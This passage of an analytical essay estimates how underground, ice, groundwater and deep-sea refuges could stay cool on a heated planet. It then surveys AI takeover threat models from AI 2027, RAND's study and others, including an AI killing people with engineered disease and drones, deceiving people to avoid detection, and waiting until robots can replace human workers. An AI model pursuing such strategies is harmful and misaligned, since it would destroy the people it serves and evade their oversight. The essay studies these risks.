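| 200 m | 20°C | 3.0 kW | 350 years | 230 years |
| 300 m | 23°C | 2.1 kW | 600 years | 420 years |
| 500 m | 28°C | 0.2 kW | Almost there already | Almost there already |
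| 1,000 m | 40°C | None: the rock heats the refuge | Already hotter | Already hotter |

As the rock warms, it cools the refuge steadily less, and at 28°C it stops cooling it. The most useful depth is about 200 metres, which is deep enough to delay the surface heat for centuries and shallow enough for the rock to start out cool. Cellars and ordinary shelters are far too shallow. These figures assume that the surface warms all at once, so a gradual rise would give every depth more time.

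Cold, ancient rock is a better site. In Finland's Pyhäsalmi mine, the rock 1.4 kilometres down is only about 23°C, and surface heat would take thousands of years to warm it much. But a refuge there would have to shed its own heat into rock only five degrees cooler than itself, so it would need about twice as much tunnel as one with a ten-degree difference.

The same delay means that a refuge could keep warming after the surface cooled. If the surface stayed at 60°C for 50 years and then returned to normal, heat already in the ground would continue to sink, and rock at 100 metres would warm for about another 35 years, peaking about 6°C above its original temperature. People who had planned to leave once the surface cooled could manage this, but those who stayed below would have to live with the rising heat.

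### Ice, groundwater and the deep sea

Baum and colleagues suggested removing heat from an underground refuge by laying networks of pipes in the rock, or by building the refuge near running groundwater or inside a glacier.

A refuge inside an ice sheet could cool itself by melting ice, which absorbs about 334 kilojoules per kilogram. A refuge producing 32 kilowatts of heat would melt some 3,000 tonnes a year, a block about 15 metres on each side. An ice sheet three kilometres thick holds far more ice than that. But ice flows under its own weight and closes up tunnels. The US Army abandoned Camp Century, a base under the Greenland ice with its own small nuclear reactor, in the 1960s partly for that reason. An ice sheet would also melt quickly on a very hot planet. Bare ice loses roughly 8 millimetres of water a day for each degree that the air is above freezing. If polar air averaged 40°C,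 the ice would lose more than 100 metres a year, and the thickest ice would be gone in about 30 years. This estimate is rough, because glaciologists have measured the melt rate only in much cooler air.

Groundwater cools a refuge best while the water itself is cool. In *Analyses of Heat Dissipation Techniques for Protective Shelters* (1963), Stephenson and Herndon of the Naval Civil Engineering Laboratory compared seven ways to cool a shelter for 100 people that had to shed about 13 kilowatts of heat. They found well water very attractive because about 67 litres a minute at 19°C would be enough, and people could drink it and pump it by hand if the power failed. Most of the alternatives were for short emergencies. Ten steel tubes full of crushed rock would cool the shelter for five hours, and two tanks of compressed air would cool it for the eight hours that Stephenson and Herndon expected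 it to stay sealed. A buried loop of pipe 180 metres long in good soil could remove all the heat on the first day, but only about two-thirds of it after two weeks.

Well water at 25°C, as in south Florida, was already too warm for their design. After a large rise in surface temperature, water in shallow wells everywhere would pass 25°C within a few years. Deeper water would stay cool for longer if it moved slowly, because a fast-flowing aquifer could bring in warm water from the surface long before the heat arrived through solid rock. But slow water carries away little heat, so the old, sealed aquifers that Horn recommends for clean drinking water would be poor coolers.

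A refuge could also store its own cold water. *TM-5-855-4*, a US Army manual, calls for this at protected sites because an attack could destroy a river or pond used for cooling. In the manual's example, an installation has to absorb about 590 kilowatts of heat for ten days, with the water warming from 11°C to 38°C. If the surrounding rock absorbed none of the heat, this would take about 4,500 tonnes of water. Absorbing the same load for a year would take about 160,000 tonnes, so stored water is better suited to a siege than to a permanently hotter climate.

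The deep sea is the largest store of cold water on Earth. Most of the water below about a kilometre is at 4°C or less. A megawatt of heat would warm a flow of 50 litres a second by only about 5°C, so even a refuge's farm would be easy to cool. A research park on the coast of Hawaii pumps up water at about 6°C from 900 metres down.

The oceans would take a long time to heat. They weigh about 1.4 billion billion tonnes, and warming them by 30°C would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ joules. An economy using 1,000 times today's energy would give off that much waste heat in about 270 years, and one using 10,000 times as much would do so in about 27. Waste heat alone could not warm the sea much faster than this, because some of the heat would escape to space first. The deep sea would also warm later than the surface, because warm water floats on cold water. Deep water is cold today because it sank near the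 poles in winter, and the sea takes something like 1,000 years to turn over. If polar winters became warm, no new cold water would sink, but the old water would probably stay cool for centuries.

A deep-sea refuge could therefore stay cool longer than one in ordinary rock, except perhaps with the fastest industrial growth. But at 900 metres its hull would have to withstand about 90 times the air pressure at sea level, and salt water would corrode its pumps and pipes. A refuge on shore could stay dry and draw up cold water through a long pipe, but a storm or a passing anchor could break the pipe.

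### Pumping the heat out

A heat pump moves heat from a cool place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does, so it could cool a refuge even when the surface was far hotter. The least work this can take is

W = Q × (Th − Tc) / Tc

where Tc is the temperature on the cold side and Th on the hot side, both in kelvin. Real machines need about twice as much. Suppose the cold coil inside the refuge is at 15°C and the hot coil outside is 15°C hotter than the air around it. With a surface at 60°C, moving 32 kilowatts would take about 13 kilowatts of electricity. With a surface at 100°C it would take 22. For a megawatt of farm heat, the pumps would need about 420 or 690 kilowatts.

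A refuge with a farm and a reactor could produce that much, although it would also have to get rid of the reactor's waste heat, two or three units for each unit of electricity. The reactor's steam would be hot enough to pass that heat to the surface directly. But a power station gets less electricity from its fuel when it releases its waste heat somewhere hotter. For steam at 300°C, the theoretical maximum efficiency falls from 47% with the condenser at 30°C to 32% with the condenser at 115°C.

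Ordinary cooling equipment would not work in such heat. According to the Army's manual, cooling water hotter than about 38 to 43°C damages refrigeration machines. R-410A, a common refrigerant in modern air conditioners, cannot condense above about 71°C. Industrial heat pumps that use other fluids already deliver heat above 100°C, so the problem is solvable, but the builders would need to choose the equipment before the surface warmed.

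The hot coil is the weak point because it has to be outside. Stephenson and Herndon planned to keep theirs in an exhaust duct during an attack, after which two men would carry it out and connect it in a few minutes. That work would be uncomfortable at 60°C. A coil left outside for decades would face dust, corrosion and storms, and people or machines might remove it for its metal. If it failed, the residents would have to turn off the crop lamps within hours, and they would lose the harvest if the repair took a long time.

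The occupants could keep the whole system underground by pumping the heat into distant rock. If the hot fluid were at 75°C and the rock started at 20°C, the rock around each metre of borehole would still absorb about 160 watts after 60 years. The 32 kilowatts from 100 people and their basic machines, plus the heat from the pump itself, would need only about 300 metres of borehole, or somewhat more if the pipes made poor contact with the rock. Rock 100 metres from the hole would warm by less than one degree over the 60 years. A farm would need about nine kilometres of borehole, drilled as dozens of widely spaced holes, and the reactor's waste heat would need more.

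Compressor-driven cooling is probably the best design for a refuge on a very hot planet, since it needs no ice, river or anything else on the surface. However, it needs constant electricity, and the compressors wear out.

A refuge without a farm could stay cool without a heat pump. At a depth of 200 metres, about 700 metres of tunnel would stay below 28°C for 60 years with 100 people living in it, and the surface heat would take centuries to arrive. But their stored grain would run out or spoil long before then. To stay longer, they would have to grow food, and removing the farm's heat would take pumps or some 20 kilometres of tunnel. Depth can hold off surface heat for decades or centuries, but if the surface never cooled, the residents would eventually need machines that nobody has yet kept running for even ten years without outside supplies.

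## Would an AI hunt down, ignore or spare people in refuges?

An AI that controlled the world's industry and wanted everyone dead could probably find most refuges, because it could search indefinitely. An AI that was indifferent to people might leave a remote group alone for years, until its factories ruined the group's surroundings. An AI that cared about people even slightly could spare them all with little loss to its other goals, so a refuge would matter mainly during the takeover. Researchers disagree about which is most likely, largely because they disagree about what goals such a system would have.

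### Hunted

The best-known account of an AI hunting survivors is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese AI secretly agree to hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments trust. By early 2030, Consensus-1's robot factories have filled their special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. The remaining people are in the way, so Consensus-1 kills most of them with engineered diseases, then uses drones to kill the few who are left, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines".

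The scenario mentions refuges only in that half-sentence and does not explain how drones would open a bunker or reach a submarine. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been under pressure to keep the story short. But the imbalance of forces matters more than the method. In the scenario, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, so an AI could lose thousands of them breaking into each bunker without running short. Beckstead likewise thought that hostile forces could easily destroy survivors, but he did not ask whether they would bother.

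An AI would have the strongest reason to go after survivors who could hurt it. A fishing village could not, but a missile submarine carries nuclear warheads, and it is protected because nobody can find it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing would have reached a level otherwise expected 50 years after that boat's retirement. Research cannot change how quickly seawater absorbs light and radio waves, but even an undetected crew can hide only until its food runs out.

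Turchin and Green propose a refuge submarine that would be unarmed and painted yellow to look harmless. That might protect it from an AI that removed only threats, but would make it an easier target for one that wanted everyone dead.

Refuges on land have a different weakness, since building them leaves behind contracts, delivery records and workers who remember the site. A journalist exposed the secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier resort, and an AI that could read most of the world's business records would find such places far more easily.

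### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

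RAND examined three routes by which AI might wipe out humanity. The verdicts below come from its report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length.

| Route | What the team found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and would make less soot than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs | No plausible way to extinction |
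| Engineered pandemics | A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000, but several diseases together might kill nearly everyone they reached | Could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating | A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable | A true extinction threat |

Dispersal matters most in the second row, the pandemic. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and he expects communities to isolate themselves once they understand the danger. An AI would have to go after them one by one. This is the best case for refuges in the study, because isolated groups could keep a terrible pandemic from causing extinction. Refuges would help much less against deliberate heating of the planet, because greenhouse gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, far longer than any bunker's food.

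The team concluded that an AI would need four abilities to cause extinction by any of these routes, and would fail if it lacked one:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It can control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It can keep running without people to maintain it.
4. It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection.

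An AI's dependence on human workers gives people some protection for now. Humanoid robots are still scarce, so an AI that killed most people today would soon lose the power stations it runs on. But this also gives a hostile AI a reason to wait. In the AI 2027 scenario, Consensus-1 does not attack until its robots can run everything, so it has no need for the survivors in refuges.

It is less clear that the first ability is required. RAND's team argued that nobody could make the planet too hot for people by accident, because the work would have to be hidden from governments. That is reasonable while governments are in charge. But if AI already controlled the economy, it would not need to hide the work, and economic growth alone could heat the planet that much. The study looked at three weapons and did not consider ordinary industry.

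Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain disaster. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more AI safety research. The report adds that a capable attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

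### An AI with no deadline

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), which argues that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. After German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The article says an AI could likewise take control first, by force or persuasion, and then cause extinction by any means and over any timespan. In a comment below the article, the Observatory adds that the AI would have billions of years to do it.

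If that is right, dispersal only buys time. Suppose that a hidden refuge has a 1% chance of discovery each year. The chance that it is still hidden after n years is

0.99^n

which is 55% after 60 years and less than 1% after 500. Ten such refuges would have only about a 6% chance between them of keeping even one secret for 500 years. An AI that kept improving its search would shorten those times.

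After the Netherlands surrendered, the occupiers murdered about 100,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews. Roughly 25,000 people went into hiding, and perhaps 16,000 of them survived. Neighbours fed them, and the occupation ended after five years. People hiding from an AI would have no neighbours to feed them if everyone outside were dead, and the danger might never end.

The Observatory shows that an AI in control could cause extinction, but not that it would. Human conquerors usually wanted their subjects to work and pay taxes. An AI with its own robots would not need people for that, but this doesn't tell us whether it would have a reason to get rid of them.

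### Would defences improve too?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts most of *AI 2027* for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He points out that the leading AI in the story gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though the story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

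He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once that they are infected could cut it threefold, and that a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by half as much again. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

and he gives a range of 10 to 20. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would stop even measles from spreading. A tenfold cut would not quite do it. The multiplication also assumes that the measures don't overlap, but filters at work do little for somebody who is already at home with a positive test.

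Buterin argues that a high chance of such an attack even partially failing might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he does not expect people to come through unharmed. Refuges could add to that chance, but only if the survivors could do some damage afterwards. That ability would also give the AI a reason to hunt them.

He names three conditions for such defences to work. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everybody's defences at once, and it must not dominate the news so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. A small refuge could meet these conditions more easily than a country, because it can stay off computer networks, guard its own doors and recruit people who already believe in the danger.

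Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), his post about the essay. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to people, so there is no friendly second-strongest AI to install the filters. The hostile systems would neglect or sabotage any defences that might work. He thinks even a loyal AI would probably lose if it were six months behind.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's work on the industrial explosion, replied that six months should not matter much when new infrastructure takes years to build. He also suggested that a company could ask its AI and a group of human experts to list the 50 most promising defences, and treat a good idea that only the experts had as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant. He said outside experts could already list governance reforms that OpenAI ought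 to make, yet few people conclude from its failure to make them that the company is evil.

Kokotajlo is more convincing about the world he describes, in which every leading AI is on the same side. He concedes that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. He would also be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of one another and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he thinks this unlikely, since making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months. He expects real events to be messier than the story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. A long, messy war would be better for refuges, because some might escape attention while it lasted.

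### Too remote to be worth the trouble

Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might decide it would take too many resources to seek out small, remote groups that posed no immediate risk to it. They add that the AI's assessment could change.

Their most hopeful example involves much simpler machines: a large army of military drones that might receive a wrong command or catch a computer virus, and start attacking everyone it found. People on a remote island without robots could live unnoticed until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. A year's food might be enough to outlast the attack.

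If the AI runs its own industry, people in refuges can rely less on a search being too much effort. If one machine could inspect ten square kilometres a day, a million of them could cover the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land in about two weeks, and in *AI 2027* a million robots is one month's production. A search would also take a smaller share of the AI's resources as its industry grows. If output doubled every year, a search that would take 1% of those resources now would take about 0.001% in ten years.

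People have thought such searches worthwhile with far fewer resources than the AI would have. During the Second World War, Germany used remote islands in the Southern Ocean as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen, the refuge Turchin and Green prefer, to check whether Germans were hiding there.

An AI that saw no need to search for refuges might still reach them as it built over more land. Consensus-1 spends about three months expanding around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, before deciding they are too much of an obstacle. A remote island would probably be among the last places it needed. Kerguelen, for example, is only about 0.005% of the world's land. But heat and pollution from the AI's industry would reach the island long before construction did.

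### What it would cost to spare people

The case for mercy starts from how little it would cost an AI to leave the Earth its sunlight. The share of the Sun's output that falls on the planet is

R² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. That is about one part in two billion.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to his wealth, comes to $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system makes people safe. But as a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*,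 another posting of the essay, pointed out, it doesn't settle what an AI with some slight concern for people would do.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an AI with even slight concern for humans might spare them. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about a half, while Yudkowsky thinks it nearly certain. To keep the planet habitable, the AI would have to give up some sunlight and hold back its industry on Earth, but Christiano guesses that this would delay it by something like a month. An AI that valued human lives at even a billionth of what it valued everything else might accept that delay.

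Human behaviour gives some support to both sides. The same share of the world's yearly output would be about $50,000, and people spend far more than that on saving a single bird species. But people also keep driving species extinct, usually because those who destroy a habitat are not the ones who care about the species living there. If many AI systems ran the economy, one that cared a little about humans would have to restrain the others.

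Ryan Greenblatt concludes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a large fraction of people would die in a takeover but that literal extinction seems unlikely. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and thinks that moderate disagreements on this point shouldn't change what most people do. They should, however, matter to someone deciding whether to build a refuge. A refuge that lasted through the takeover could save everyone inside if the AI killed many people while seizing power and then tolerated the rest, but it would hardly matter if the AI would kill everyone or nobody.

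People might also try to bargain for their lives. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that an AI competing with other AIs might offer people a share of future resources in return for help. Another replied that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with something so much smarter than they were, and that it could rig any tool it gave them for checking. This objection is strong for an AI that is far ahead of people, but weaker for earlier systems that still depend on them. Residents of a sealed refuge would have little to offer, so they would need somebody outside to include them in the deal.

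An AI that cared slightly about people might still not leave them free on a healthy planet. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone but keeps brain scans of its victims and the genomes of every species. It also breeds human-like creatures, which are to people "what corgis are to wolves", to sit in imitation offices and approve of its work. An AI that regarded a stored copy as good enough would have no reason to leave a living group alone.

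### Bunkers for the people who build AI

AI developers have become more open about these dangers. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers warned publicly that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Some people in the industry had thought about shelter long before.

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that the company would build a bunker before it released artificial general intelligence, and that staff could choose whether to enter it. According to Hao, he worried that governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger its inventors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. In 2023,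 he said a bunker would not help if artificial general intelligence went wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has an underground shelter on his ranch in Hawaii, which he has compared to a basement.

Altman is probably right if the AI is hunting people. Newspapers have printed the location of Zuckerberg's ranch, and the executives' own companies hold a great deal of information about where they go. If the AI ignored people, they could live in their refuges until their supplies ran out or their machines failed, and would then have to come out into whatever environment the AI's industry had left.

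A bunker would be most useful against human enemies, as Sutskever apparently intended, or during a violent takeover by an AI that later left survivors alone. Even in such a takeover, people would have to enter the bunker early if the AI used diseases like those in *AI 2027*, which spread through cities before anyone falls ill.
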